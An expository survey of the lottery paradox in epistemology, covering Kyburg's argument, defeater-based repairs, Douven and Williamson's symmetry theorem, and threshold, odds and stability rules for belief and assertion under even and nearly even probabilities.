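# What may be asserted when the evidence is spread evenly over many possibilities

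## The fair lottery and the question it raises

In a fair lottery every ticket has the same chance of winning. Philosophers have used such lotteries since about 1960 to study what a person may believe or say when the evidence makes something very likely but not certain. A standard example has 1,000 tickets, numbered 1 to 1,000. Exactly one will win, and the organisers have not yet held the draw. Everyone involved knows this and nothing more, so the evidence does not favour any ticket over another.

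Suppose someone asks which ticket will win. A speaker who knows only the set-up could give several answers, which differ in how probable they are and in how many tickets they exclude.

| Reply | Probability | Tickets excluded as winners | Non-trivial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ticket 7 will win" | 0.001 | 999 | Yes |
| "Ticket 7 will lose" | 0.999 | 1 | Yes |
| "The winner is between 1 and 900" | 0.9 | 100 | Yes |
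| "Some ticket will win" | 1 | 0 | No |
| "Ticket 7 has a 1 in 1,000 chance" | 1, given the set-up | 0 | No |
| "I don't know" | None, since it makes no claim about the draw | 0 | No |

An assertion is non-trivial if it rules out at least one possibility that the evidence leaves open. "Ticket 7 will lose" meets this minimum because it rules out only the possibility that ticket 7 wins. It is a typical lottery statement, meaning one supported only by its high probability. "I don't know" is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer.

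"Ticket 7 has a 1 in 1,000 chance" is true whichever ticket wins, so it rules out no result. A speaker who knows that the lottery is fair and has 1,000 tickets can be certain of the odds without knowing whether any particular ticket will win. The statement may still be useful to a hearer who did not know how many tickets there were. If the speaker suspected that someone had rigged the draw, the odds would become uncertain, and stating them would no longer be trivial.

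### Credences and questions

A credence is a degree of confidence in a statement, measured as a probability from 0 to 1. In the fair lottery, a reasonable person has a credence of 0.001 that any particular ticket will win. Adding the credences for 900 tickets gives a credence of 0.9 that one of them will win. A distribution is even (mathematicians usually say "uniform") if it assigns the same probability to every possibility. It is nearly even if the probabilities differ only slightly, for example because worn balls in the drawing machine give some tickets a chance of 0.0009 and others 0.0011.

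Whether a distribution is even also depends on the question. A question here divides the open possibilities into mutually exclusive answers that together cover them all. "Which ticket will win?" has 1,000 answers, each with a probability of 0.001. "Will ticket 7 win?" is about the same draw but has two answers, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999.

The informativeness of a statement is the share of a question's answers that it rules out. For the question of which ticket will win, "the winner is between 1 and 900" has an informativeness of 0.1 and a probability of 0.9. These two figures add up to 1 for every statement about the result of the fair lottery, because each ticket that a speaker excludes lowers the probability by 0.001. A more informative statement therefore raises the risk of error by the same amount, whichever tickets it excludes. When the distribution is uneven, the choice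 of tickets matters. If ticket 7 had a chance of 0.5 and the other 999 tickets shared the rest, "ticket 7 will win" would exclude 999 answers and still have a probability of 0.5.

### From credence to belief

People have degrees of confidence, but they also simply believe things, disbelieve them or suspend judgement. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, points out that the two must be closely connected, since someone who claimed to believe a statement while thinking its negation more likely would strike everyone as unreasonable. The controversy is about what the connection is. Formal work looks for an acceptance rule, which *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) defines as a function from a person's probabilities to their all-or-nothing beliefs.

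The simplest acceptance rule is the threshold rule, which says to believe a statement exactly when its probability exceeds a fixed value below 1. The philosopher Richard Foley named it the Lockean thesis. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* that the threshold cannot be below one half, because a statement and its negation could then both pass. Most discussions assume a value much closer to 1.

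Under the conjunction principle, if each of two statements is acceptable, then so is the statement that both are true. This seems obvious, and ordinary deductive reasoning constantly relies on it, since a person who accepts the premises of an argument one by one normally goes on to use them together.

### Kyburg's paradox

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg found that the threshold rule and the conjunction principle conflict in a fair lottery. According to *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012), he first presented this at a meeting in 1959 and published it in 1961, in the middle of a book that had no index. With 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.99, the argument runs as follows.

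1. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 999/1,000, or 0.999. This exceeds 0.99, so "ticket 1 will lose" is acceptable.
2. The same calculation applies to ticket 2, ticket 3 and all the others. There are now 1,000 acceptable lottery statements.
3. By the conjunction principle, "tickets 1 and 2 will both lose" is acceptable. Combining this with the statement about ticket 3 makes "tickets 1, 2 and 3 will all lose" acceptable, and so on through the whole series.
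4. The last statement in the series is "every ticket will lose", which is therefore acceptable.
5. The set-up makes it certain that one ticket will win. "Some ticket will win" has a probability of 1 and is acceptable at any threshold.
6. One more use of the conjunction principle makes it acceptable that every ticket will lose and some ticket will win, which is a contradiction.

The threshold rule and the conjunction principle conflict well before step 6. The probability that the first *k* tickets will all lose is 1 − *k*/1,000. For nine tickets it is 0.991, which is above the threshold. For ten it is 0.99, which is not, so the threshold rule excludes a statement that the conjunction principle makes acceptable. Each added ticket lowers the probability by only 0.001, but it falls to 0.5 at 500 tickets and to zero at 1,000.

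Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because for any threshold *t* below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets brings it back. This means more than 100 tickets for a threshold of 0.99 and more than 10,000 for a threshold of 0.9999. In a 1970 version, which Makinson reproduces, Kyburg used a million tickets, so the statement that a given ticket will lose had a probability of 0.999999. If probability alone is ever enough for acceptance, Kyburg argued, it must be enough there, and it is hard to say how such a statement differs from the statistical hypotheses that people accept without hesitation.

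If the number of tickets stays the same, a high enough threshold removes the contradiction, but it leaves only certain statements to believe. Flaminio and colleagues show that, with an even distribution, the threshold rule respects the conjunction principle only when the threshold is too high for any statement that leaves out even one possibility. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, a probability of 0.999 would have to be too low for belief, and the only higher probability a statement about the winning ticket can have is 1.

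The paradox can also arise when the tickets have unequal chances. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) considers a biased lottery in which each ticket has a slightly different probability of winning. If the chances range from 0.0009 to 0.0011, every lottery statement still has a probability of at least 0.9989, and all six steps hold at a threshold of 0.99. A very uneven lottery can avoid the paradox. Flaminio and colleagues give the example of a distribution in which one possibility is more probable than all the others together. Suppose that ticket 7 has a chance of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.55. A statement about the result then meets the threshold exactly when it would be true if ticket 7 won. Because these statements would all be true together if ticket 7 won, they cannot contradict one another. A person can therefore believe that ticket 7 will win and combine beliefs freely without running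 into Kyburg's problem.

### What to give up

Kyburg's answer was to drop the conjunction principle, or at least to restrict it. He joked that people who insisted on it everywhere suffered from "conjunctivitis". His approach can look natural in practice. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes a lottery whose size just matches a person's level of acceptance. The person answers with a categorical "no" when asked whether a particular ticket will win, but when asked whether two particular tickets will both lose, replies, "I don't know; but the probability is thus and so." In the 1,000-ticket lottery, a threshold of 0.9985 would produce this pattern, since one ticket loses with probability 0.999 and two tickets both lose with probability 0.998.

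However, even without the conjunction principle, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win, holds beliefs that cannot all be true. The philosopher Dana Nelkin uses this inconsistency to state the paradox without combining the beliefs into one. If it is rational to believe that a given ticket will lose, then by the same reasoning it is rational to believe this of every other ticket. It is also rational to believe that not all of them will lose. It would then be rational to hold these beliefs even after noticing that they are inconsistent, which Nelkin finds absurd.

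Kyburg accepted this consequence, and Makinson defends it with a case that involves no lottery or numbers. An author believes every statement in a book, yet writes in the preface that some errors must remain. This seems sensible, although the author's beliefs cannot all be true. The example supports the view that rational people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs. It gives weaker support to the claim that they should do so in a lottery, where the inconsistency is obvious and they can state the odds instead.

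Another response is to keep the conjunction principle and accept only what is certain. In the lottery, one would then suspend judgement about each ticket until after the draw. Kyburg objected in 1963 that this standard would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world around them. Many philosophers have therefore looked for a rule between these positions, one that normally treats high probability as enough but adds a condition to exclude the lottery statements. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, argue that a broad class of these rules ends up requiring certainty.

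Douven reports that philosophers first responded by giving up the conjunction principle, that most later thought this gave up too much and tried to replace the threshold rule instead, and that they are still nowhere near a consensus.

### Belief and assertion

Kyburg's paradox is about what a person may accept or believe, and a rule for belief does not necessarily settle what someone may assert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case, and separates it from weaker acts such as guessing and conjecturing. People keep many of their beliefs to themselves, and they also guess aloud without believing what they guess. Perhaps a ticket holder may believe that the ticket will lose but should not say so outright.

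Ordinary speech gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. DeRose (1996) imagines a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. The chance that a given ticket will lose is 0.99999995, yet it seems to DeRose that the holder is in no position to say "It's a loser," which is a flat assertion, a declarative statement without a hedge. "It's probably a loser" and "It's all but certain that it's a loser" both sound fine. The sense that the flat assertion is wrong is an intuition about a case, so it is evidence only to the extent that other speakers share it.

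A hedge is an expression such as "I think", "perhaps" or "probably" that weakens the speaker's commitment to what follows. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, show that "probably" has two uses, and that the conversation determines which one is meant. If someone asks whether ticket 7 will lose, the reply "It will probably lose" is a cautious answer about the result. If the question is how good ticket 7's chances are, the same words are an unhedged claim about the odds. In the fair lottery that claim is certain. It would still be true if ticket 7 later won, although "ticket 7 will lose" would then have been false all along.

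A speaker in the fair lottery can thus safely say that some ticket will win, state the odds, or say "I don't know". It is much less clear whether an even spread of probability permits any non-trivial flat assertion, such as "ticket 7 will lose" or "the winner is between 1 and 900". The answer depends partly on the norm of assertion, the rule that sets the condition a speaker must meet to assert something properly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists candidates that require knowledge, truth, reasonable belief or certainty. If high probability is enough to make a belief reasonable, a reasonable-belief norm permits "ticket 7 will lose", while a certainty norm forbids it. Conversely, a firm verdict on lottery statements would count in favour of some norms and against others.

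How far real distributions are from even also matters. Someone trying to recall a country's capital seldom has 1,000 equally good candidates in mind, and a language model seldom assigns equal probabilities to 1,000 possible answers. Some of these cases will resemble the biased lottery, where the paradox remained despite small differences between the tickets. In others, one answer may be more probable than all its rivals together, as ticket 7 was with a chance of 0.6, and a speaker then has much better grounds for naming it.

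## The symmetry theorem for equally probable possibilities

Some rules accept any highly probable statement unless a defeater applies, meaning a condition that cancels the support high probability would otherwise give. The defeater should apply to lottery statements but not to most other highly probable statements. Douven and Williamson examined three such defeaters and found that each one applies to every statement that is less than certain. They then proved a theorem about evenly spread probabilities that rules out a much larger family of repairs.

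### Three defeaters

All three defeaters apply to a statement because of a set it belongs to. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.99.

| Proposed by | The defeater applies if the statement belongs to | Why it covers "ticket 7 will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| John Pollock | A set of highly probable statements that cannot all be true, although any smaller selection from it could be | The 1,000 lottery statements cannot all be true, but any 999 of them can |
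| Sharon Ryan | A set of highly probable statements whose chance of all being true does not exceed the threshold | The chance that all 1,000 tickets lose is zero |
| Igor Douven | A set of highly probable statements, each of which falls to the threshold or below if the others are true | If the other 999 tickets lose, ticket 7 must win |

Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, retells the everyday example that motivates Ryan's defeater. Someone shares an office with Mark and Ned and has good reason to trust both. A book disappears while only those two are in the room. The evidence of Mark's honesty is as good as before, but it no longer seems enough to justify believing that Mark did not take the book, and the same goes for Ned.

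But a highly probable statement with no connection to lotteries also belongs to sets of these kinds. Suppose that "the museum is open" has a probability of 0.995. The argument against all three defeaters is then as follows.

1. For each ticket, form an either-or statement: "either the museum is closed or ticket 1 will lose", "either the museum is closed or ticket 2 will lose", and so on. An either-or statement is at least as probable as each of its parts, so all 1,000 have a probability of at least 0.999.
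2. Add "the museum is open" to the set. It now has 1,001 members, all above the threshold.
3. If the museum is open, each either-or statement is true only if its ticket loses. All 1,001 statements could be true together only if every ticket lost, which the set-up excludes.

Ryan's defeater now applies to "the museum is open", because the chance that the whole set is true is zero. Douven's also applies. If all the either-or statements are true, the museum must be closed, so the probability that it is open drops from 0.995 to zero. The probability of each either-or statement also drops to zero if all the other members of the set are true. Pollock's defeater applies too, because the either-or statements could all be true if the museum were closed. Any contradictory selection from the set, including the smallest, must therefore contain "the museum is open".

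This argument works for any statement whose probability lies between the threshold and 1, so the amended rules license only what is certain. Ochoa Echeverria points out that this does not make the museum belief unjustified, since a rule can fail to license a belief without forbidding it. But the amended rules still fail to license beliefs of this kind, which was the purpose of amending them.

### The theorem and its proof

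The museum argument might not apply to a more sophisticated defeater, but Douven and Williamson's theorem shows that a very wide range of defeaters fail when all possibilities are equally probable. The theorem uses three terms.

An *automorphism* is a way of exchanging statements for one another that preserves "and" and "not" and leaves every probability unchanged. In a fair lottery, swapping tickets 1 and 3 in every statement is an automorphism. It turns "the winner is 1 or 2" into "the winner is 3 or 2", which is just as probable.

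A property of statements is *structural* if every automorphism preserves it. Having a probability above 0.99 is structural, but being true is not. If ticket 1 wins, "the winner is 1 or 2" is true, but swapping tickets 1 and 3 turns it into "the winner is 3 or 2", which is false.

A property of statements is *aggregative* if, whenever two statements have it, their conjunction also has it. Truth is aggregative, but having a probability above 0.99 is not. The conjunction principle amounts to the claim that acceptability is aggregative.

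The theorem concerns a finite number of equally probable possibilities. Suppose some structural condition is sufficient for acceptability, and acceptability obeys the conjunction principle. If even one statement with a probability below 1 meets the condition, a contradiction is acceptable.

A lottery with three tickets shows why. Suppose "the winner is ticket 1 or 2" meets the condition. This statement has a probability of 2/3 and rules out ticket 3. Swapping ticket 3 with each of the others gives two more statements, "the winner is ticket 2 or 3" and "the winner is ticket 1 or 3".

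| Swap | Resulting statement | Ticket ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| None | The winner is 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | The winner is 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | The winner is 1 or 3 | 2 |

All three statements meet the condition because the condition is structural. The first two together leave only ticket 2, which the third rules out. The conjunction principle makes the three statements acceptable together, although no result of the draw would make them all true.

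The general proof follows the same route.

1. Let *A* be a statement that meets the condition and has a probability below 1. It must rule out at least one possibility. Call that possibility *x*.
2. For each possibility *y*, swap *x* and *y* throughout *A*. The new statement rules out *y*. If *A* allowed *y*, the new statement allows *x* in its place. If *A* already ruled out *y*, the swap changes nothing.
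3. Since *x* and *y* are equally probable, the swap is an automorphism. The condition is structural, so each new statement meets it and is acceptable.
4. By the conjunction principle, the statement that all of them are true is acceptable. Between them they rule out every possibility, so this statement is a contradiction.

The proof does not use a threshold or the size of the lottery, so it applies to both "ticket 7 will lose" and "the winner is between 1 and 900".

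The class of structural conditions is also very large. Douven and Williamson prove that any condition defined from structural notions with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" is itself structural. Probability, conditional probability, consistency and logical consequence are all structural, so a more complicated definition built from them in this way does not escape the theorem. The theorem covers all three defeaters in the table.

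Limiting the conjunction principle to statements that are consistent with each other does not help much either. In the three-ticket lottery, the first two statements are consistent, and together they imply that ticket 2 will win. In general, the limited principle makes acceptable some statement that is no more probable than a single possibility, which has a probability of 0.001 with 1,000 tickets. Kyburg describes a similar result in *Probabilistic Acceptance*. If a person goes through the tickets in order and accepts that each will lose as long as this creates no inconsistency, they end up accepting that the last ticket will win, so the accepted winner depends on the order.

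### What new evidence does to an even distribution

Perhaps acceptance should depend on how a statement became probable. The statement that a given lottery ticket will lose is probable from the start, whereas most ordinary beliefs become probable when someone learns something. A rule could accept a statement only if its high probability came from the right kind of learning.

The standard account of learning is conditionalization. When a person learns that *E* is true, their new probability for any statement becomes their old probability for that statement given *E*. Suppose a reliable source reports that the winning number is even. The probability of each of the 500 odd tickets falls to zero, and the probability of each of the 500 even ones rises from 0.001 to 0.002. Douven and Williamson call this kind of distribution quasi-equiprobable, which means that all the possibilities still open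 have the same probability. If the source adds that the number is no higher than 100, only 50 tickets remain, each with a probability of 0.02.

Conditionalization always preserves this pattern, because it removes some possibilities and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Two tickets that are still open at the end were also equally probable at every earlier stage. Swapping them leaves the history of probabilities unchanged, so a rule that refers to this history still cannot treat them differently. If, after the first report, the rule has us accept that ticket 8 will lose, it must have us accept the same of every other even ticket. We then accept that no even ticket will win, which has a probability of zero.

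The philosopher Richard Jeffrey noticed that some experiences make nothing certain. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight may make it more probable that the cloth is green without settling the matter. For a case with two alternatives, *E* and not-*E*, Jeffrey's rule is:

new P(*A*) = new P(*E*) × old P(*A* given *E*) + new P(not-*E*) × old P(*A* given not-*E*)

If a muffled announcement raises the probability of an even number to 0.8, each even ticket gets 0.0016 and each odd ticket 0.0004. No ticket has been ruled out, but the tickets are no longer equally probable. Swapping an even ticket with an odd one now changes probabilities, so step 3 of the proof fails.

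Douven and Williamson doubt that Jeffrey's rule matters much for rational belief, so they do not regard it as a real way around the theorem. But Jeffrey's rule is only one way to arrive at unequal probabilities. For example, a lottery drawn with worn balls has unequal probabilities before anyone learns anything.

Some of the symmetry also survives the muffled announcement, since the even-numbered tickets are still interchangeable. If a structural condition makes "ticket 8 will lose" acceptable, at a probability of 0.9984, the conjunction principle still leads to "no even-numbered ticket will win". That statement is not a contradiction, but its probability is only 0.2, so a speaker should hardly accept it.

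### Probabilities that are only nearly equal

If every ticket has a different chance, however small the differences, no swap preserves the probabilities, so the only automorphism is the one that changes nothing. Every property then counts as structural, and the theorem has no consequences.

Even slightly unequal chances can let a rule accept uncertain statements without contradiction. Suppose ticket 1 in a three-ticket lottery has a 0.334 chance of winning, the others have 0.333 each, and a rule accepts any statement with a probability of at least 0.667. The rule accepts "the winner is 1 or 2" and "the winner is 1 or 3", but not "the winner is 2 or 3", which has a probability of 0.666. The accepted statements are consistent, but together they imply that ticket 1 will win, which is wrong about two times in three.

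Kyburg makes the same complaint about a rule that Keith Lehrer proposed in 1975, under which a person may accept a highly probable statement only if it is more probable than every competitor. In a fair lottery, the rule doesn't allow a person to accept that any given ticket will lose, because all such statements are equally probable. But if each ticket has a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before, the person can accept that the least likely ticket will lose, then, taking this as settled, that the next one will lose, and so on until only the most likely ticket remains. If the chances run from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the person ends up accepting that a ticket with a 0.0011 probability of winning will win.

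A tiny inequality in the odds can thus decide whether a rule is consistent, but it hardly improves a speaker's grounds for asserting that a ticket will win. Someone forced to pick a ticket has a reason to pick the likeliest, but if its probability is 0.0011, the statement that it will win would be false 9,989 times in 10,000. A rule that forbids every uncertain statement in a fair lottery but permits this one after a minute change in the odds gives that change too much weight.

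Douven and Williamson have a version of the theorem for one kind of uneven distribution. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the organisers will cancel the draw, and each of the 1,000 tickets has a 0.00099 chance of winning. The tickets are still interchangeable, so a structural condition that makes "ticket 7 will not win" acceptable also leads to accepting "no ticket will win", which has a probability of 0.01. More generally, suppose the equally probable possibilities have a combined probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. If a statement with a probability below 1 − ε meets the condition, then some statement with a probability of at most ε is acceptable. This result covers an even distribution with a small irregular remainder, but not a lottery in which every ticket has a slightly different chance.

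### Does the theorem show as much as it claims?

In *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?* (2010), Chandler objects that the theorem does not generalise the argument against the three defeaters and lacks the force that Douven and Williamson claim for it. The two arguments do differ in scope. The museum argument needs a fair lottery in the background but works however unequal the museum's chances of being open or closed are, whereas the theorem needs equal probabilities throughout. A rule that accepts no uncertain proposition in a fair lottery might still accept many elsewhere, and the theorem would not show that such a rule is trivial.

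The result also gives an exact description of lottery statements for lotteries with equal chances, and Chandler argues that this makes it possible to build a rule that actually avoids the paradox.

Ochoa Echeverria's own proposal also relies on equal chances. Her defeater applies to sets of highly probable statements that are all equally probable and probably not all true. Lottery statements form such a set, but the statements in the museum example do not, because "the museum is open" has a probability of 0.995 and each either-or statement has a probability of 0.999005. Ochoa Echeverria concedes that the paradox also arises when probabilities vary slightly, and her defeater would not apply in those cases.

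A more serious difficulty is that unequal possibilities can often be redrawn as equal ones. Smith, in *The Arbitrariness of Belief*, starts with a spinner that has six numbered sectors, the first of which is fifteen times as large as each of the others. If we imagine fourteen lines dividing the large sector equally, the spinner has twenty equal segments, and "the spinner landed on a number between 1 and 5" rules out just one of them.

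The same method works for statements that have nothing to do with chance devices. Suppose a trustworthy friend says that Vientiane is the capital of Laos, which gives the statement a probability of 0.9. Now take an unrelated matter with nine equally probable outcomes, such as which single-digit number someone last rolled on a ten-sided die. Combining "Vientiane is the capital" with each outcome gives nine cases, and "Vientiane is not the capital" is a tenth. Each of the ten has a probability of 0.1. Believing the friend therefore amounts to rejecting one of ten equally probable cases, just as believing that a particular lottery ticket will lose amounts to rejecting one of the equally probable winners.

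This recipe works for any probability *r*/*k*, where *r* and *k* are whole numbers. It divides the statement into *r* cases and its negation into *k* − *r*, each with a probability of 1/*k*. Ochoa Echeverria's defeater then applies to far too many statements. In the Vientiane example, each of the ten cases has a statement that rules out only that case. All ten statements have a probability of 0.9, and one of them must be false. "Vientiane is the capital" is one of the ten, so the defeater applies to it with any threshold below 0.9.

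Redrawing the possibilities also produces Kyburg's paradox in the very uneven lottery that seemed to avoid it, where ticket 7 has a 0.6 chance of winning and the threshold is 0.55. An unrelated three-way spinner can divide the possibility that ticket 7 wins into three equal cases, and an unrelated coin toss can divide the possibility that it loses into two. Each of the five cases then has a probability of 0.2. The threshold rule accepts every statement that covers three of them, but those statements cannot all be true, so the accepted beliefs are consistent only if the spinner and the coin are left out.

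### Infinitely many possibilities

Douven and Williamson's proof also assumes that the number of possibilities is finite. With infinitely many, equally numerous sets of possibilities need not be equally probable. An infinite set can be split into two parts that are each as numerous as the whole. If equal numbers meant equal probabilities, each part would be as probable as the whole, which is possible only if the whole has a probability of zero. Douven and Williamson reply that possibilities need only be detailed enough to answer the questions that matter in a given situation, and that a good rule must at least work for simple finite cases.

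Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, finds this reply insufficient, partly because some questions, such as those about exact measurements, have infinitely many possible answers. His theorem drops the requirement of equal probabilities and assumes instead that any statement with a positive probability has a stronger version with a lower but still positive probability. Adding the result of an unrelated coin toss to the statement normally produces such a version. A statement with a probability of *r*/*k* and its negation can then together be divided into *k* equally probable cases, so the swaps work as before and a contradiction again becomes acceptable.

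The theorem also requires that probabilities behave regularly when infinitely many statements are combined, and that the statement's probability be a ratio of whole numbers. The rule must also keep accepting a statement when someone ignores finer distinctions. The conditions in Pollock's and Douven's rules have this feature, and Smith finds it hard to imagine a well-motivated rule without it. He also notes that no theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution.

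When a speaker is thinking only about whether ticket 7 will win, the crucial assumption is that the rule would still accept the statement if all the finer possibilities were considered. This assumption can fail for a rule that judges statements relative to the question under discussion, because that question does not involve the spinner or the coin.

### Ways out

Ochoa Echeverria thinks the theorem should count against the conjunction principle. She argues that a justified statement needs enough support from the evidence, that enough support requires a high enough probability, and that combining statements lowers their probability. Two independent statements with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of 0.49, which is below even a threshold of one half. A defender of the principle could reply that two such statements are never both acceptable, but Ochoa Echeverria points out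 that no probability requirement short of certainty can guarantee this.

One can give up the principle and still reason from several premises. Kyburg shows that if each of *k* statements has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probability that all are true is at least 1 − *k*ε, whether or not the statements are independent. A scientist who rejects two hypotheses at the 0.01 level can therefore reject both together at the 0.02 level. With a threshold of 0.99, it takes at least 100 premises to reach a contradiction. However, some versions of the paradox, such as Nelkin's, do not use the principle, so Kelp (2017) argues in *Lotteries and justification* that a satisfactory solution must deny that high probability is enough for justified belief.

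A second option is to accept only what is certain. This is less drastic if certainty is common, and on Williamson's view it is, because everything a person knows has a probability of 1 on that person's evidence. Smith raises a difficulty about reasonable beliefs that are false. John says he was born in 1972, and a listener believes him, but John's parents destroyed the records and lied to him about the year. Bob also believes John was born in 1972, but only because he thinks John has the personality of people born that year. Neither belief is certain, so neither is acceptable under this rule, although the listener has plainly done better than Bob. Ranking the two beliefs by probability would separate them, but a lottery belief would then rank above both.

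The remaining option is a non-structural condition, which can distinguish between equally probable possibilities. Douven and Williamson suggest that it might refer to what a person knows, or to how similar other possibilities are to the actual situation. Smith considers whether seeing something, or hearing it from a reliable person, gives a kind of support that probability does not measure. If so, the ten cases in the Vientiane example could be equally probable without being equally well supported. Douven and Williamson do not rule out a non-structural condition, but they think it far from obvious how to state a plausible one that does not require certainty.

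Even a good condition of this kind would probably not permit lottery statements in a fair draw. If it permitted all of them, the conjunction principle would lead to a contradiction. If it permitted only some, it would treat some tickets differently from others, although by assumption the speaker knows nothing that distinguishes them.

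## Belief rules applied to even, nearly even and random distributions

The symmetry theorem allows a rule that accepts nothing uncertain in a fair lottery but accepts some uncertain statements when the probabilities are unequal. Two recent rules do this while keeping the conjunction principle. How much they permit depends on how unequal the probabilities must be before the rules accept anything uncertain.

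### Three rules

In *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, Douven and Rott compare these two rules with the threshold rule. They define all three using one number, θ (theta), which is at least 0.5 and below 1. A higher θ makes each rule stricter.

The threshold rule is already familiar:

believe *A* exactly when P(*A*) > θ

The odds-threshold rule, or odds rule for short, compares every possibility with the likeliest one:

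discard a possibility if its probability is less than (1 − θ)/θ × the probability of the likeliest possibility

A person then believes whatever is true in all the possibilities that remain. At θ = 0.8 the factor (1 − θ)/θ is 0.25, so the rule discards any possibility less than a quarter as likely as the most likely one. The factor is one ninth at θ = 0.9 and one ninety-ninth at θ = 0.99. The most likely possibility always remains, and all the beliefs are true in it, so they cannot contradict each other. Lin and Kelly (2011) defend a version of this rule in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*. They credit it to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who had not found a justification that satisfied him.

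The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability rule requires a person's strongest belief, the conjunction of everything they believe, to be stable. A statement *S* is stable if P(*S* given *E*) > θ for every piece of evidence *E* that is compatible with *S* and has positive probability.

Testing a statement for stability does not require going through every possible piece of evidence. The worst news for *S* is that the truth is either the least likely possibility *S* allows or one of those it excludes. If *m* is the probability of that least likely possibility and *q* is the combined probability of everything *S* excludes, the news changes the probability of *S* to *m*/(*m* + *q*). This is greater than θ exactly when

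*q* < (1 − θ)/θ × *m*

The odds rule and the stability rule therefore use the same factor in different comparisons. The odds rule compares each excluded possibility with the likeliest one, while the stability rule compares all the excluded possibilities together with the least likely one that remains. The stability test is harder to pass. Douven and Rott show that if a distribution gives a person some uncertain belief under the stability rule, it also does so under the odds rule, and that if it does so under the odds rule, it also does so under the threshold rule.

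The reverse does not hold. When three possibilities have probabilities of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 and θ is 0.8, the odds rule discards the first possibility because 1/9 is less than a quarter of 5/9, but the stability rule keeps it because 1/9 is more than a quarter of 3/9. With probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, only the threshold rule yields an uncertain belief.

A distribution can have several stable statements. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* explains that Leitgeb's original rule requires a person to adopt the strongest of them, whereas his later "Humean thesis" allows any of them to be the person's strongest belief. Both rules allow uncertain beliefs for the same distributions.

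### The fair lottery again

In a fair lottery with enough tickets, the threshold rule leads to Kyburg's paradox, whereas the other two rules avoid it.

The odds rule discards a ticket only if it is less likely than the most likely ticket by a fixed factor. In a fair lottery all tickets are equally likely, so the rule discards none. The stability rule also discards none. Suppose someone believes that ticket 7 will lose and then learns that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 8. This evidence is compatible with the belief but lowers the belief's probability from 0.999 to 0.5. In a fair lottery of any size, both rules therefore permit belief only in what is certain.

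Lissia argues in *Cut-off points for the rational believer* that refusing to believe lottery statements has a hidden drawback. "Ticket 500 will lose" is equivalent to "if the winner is not among the first 499 tickets, it is not among the first 500 either". The lottery statements therefore form a chain like the one in the sorites paradox, where one more grain never seems to turn a few grains of sand into a heap. Anyone who keeps the conjunction principle has to refuse to believe at least one link. Under the odds and stability rules, a person believes none of the links in a fair lottery, which at least avoids an arbitrary break. But if the person were equally unsure where in a series of 1,000 grains the heap begins, the same rules would stop them from believing, at any point in the series, that the next grain makes no difference.

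### Ten options that are nearly equal

Suppose a question has ten possible answers with probabilities of 0.08, 0.085, 0.09, 0.095, 0.10, 0.10, 0.105, 0.11, 0.115 and 0.12, and that θ is 0.8.

The threshold rule gives much the same result for this list as for a fair lottery. Each option has a probability of at least 0.88 of being wrong, so a person believes each one is wrong, although one of them must be right.

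The odds rule discards an option only if its probability is below 0.03, a quarter of the leader's 0.12, and even the least likely option is far above that. The stability rule would exclude the least likely option only if that option's probability were less than a quarter of the next one's, or about 0.021. Excluding several options at once is even harder, because their probabilities add up.

The table shows how the beliefs at θ = 0.8 change as ten options become more unequal.

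| Probabilities | Threshold rule | Odds rule | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | Each option is wrong | Nothing uncertain | Nothing uncertain |
| From 0.08 to 0.12, as listed | Each option is wrong | Nothing uncertain | Nothing uncertain |
| One at 0.02, nine at about 0.109 | Each option is wrong | The weakest option is wrong | The weakest option is wrong |
| One at 0.4, nine at about 0.067 | Each of the nine weaker options is wrong | The leader is right | Nothing uncertain |
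| One at 0.82, nine at 0.02 | The leader is right | The leader is right | The leader is right |

In the fourth row, a person following the odds rule should believe an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Lin and Kelly accept that their rule can lead to belief in statements of fairly low probability, but with many possibilities the probability can be very low. Suppose ticket 7 in a 1,000-ticket lottery has 100 times the chance of any other ticket, which gives it a probability of 100/1,099, or about 0.09, of winning. Even at θ = 0.99, the odds rule rules out all the other tickets, so a person following it should believe that ticket 7 will win. A speaker who asserted this would be wrong about ten times in eleven. The stability rule never has this result, because a stable statement must have a probability above θ before any new evidence arrives.

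Douven and Rott tried adding to the odds rule a requirement that the strongest belief be more probable than θ. They found that the combined rule behaves oddly and permits too little. At low values of θ, the odds rule discards so many possibilities that the total probability of the rest seldom exceeds θ.

The stability rule's result for nearly equal options also depends on θ. At θ = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the rule allows a person to rule out an option if it is less likely than each of the others. The person may then believe that the option at 0.08 is wrong while suspending judgement about the one at 0.085.

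Flaminio and colleagues reach a related result for the threshold rule. They say that a distribution has a step if some possibility has others less probable than it and is more probable than all of those combined. They prove that a distribution has a step exactly when some threshold between 0.5 and 1 gives a person uncertain beliefs that obey the conjunction principle. Their example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, has two steps, because 0.6 is more than the other three combined (0.4) and 0.3 is more than the last two combined (0.1).

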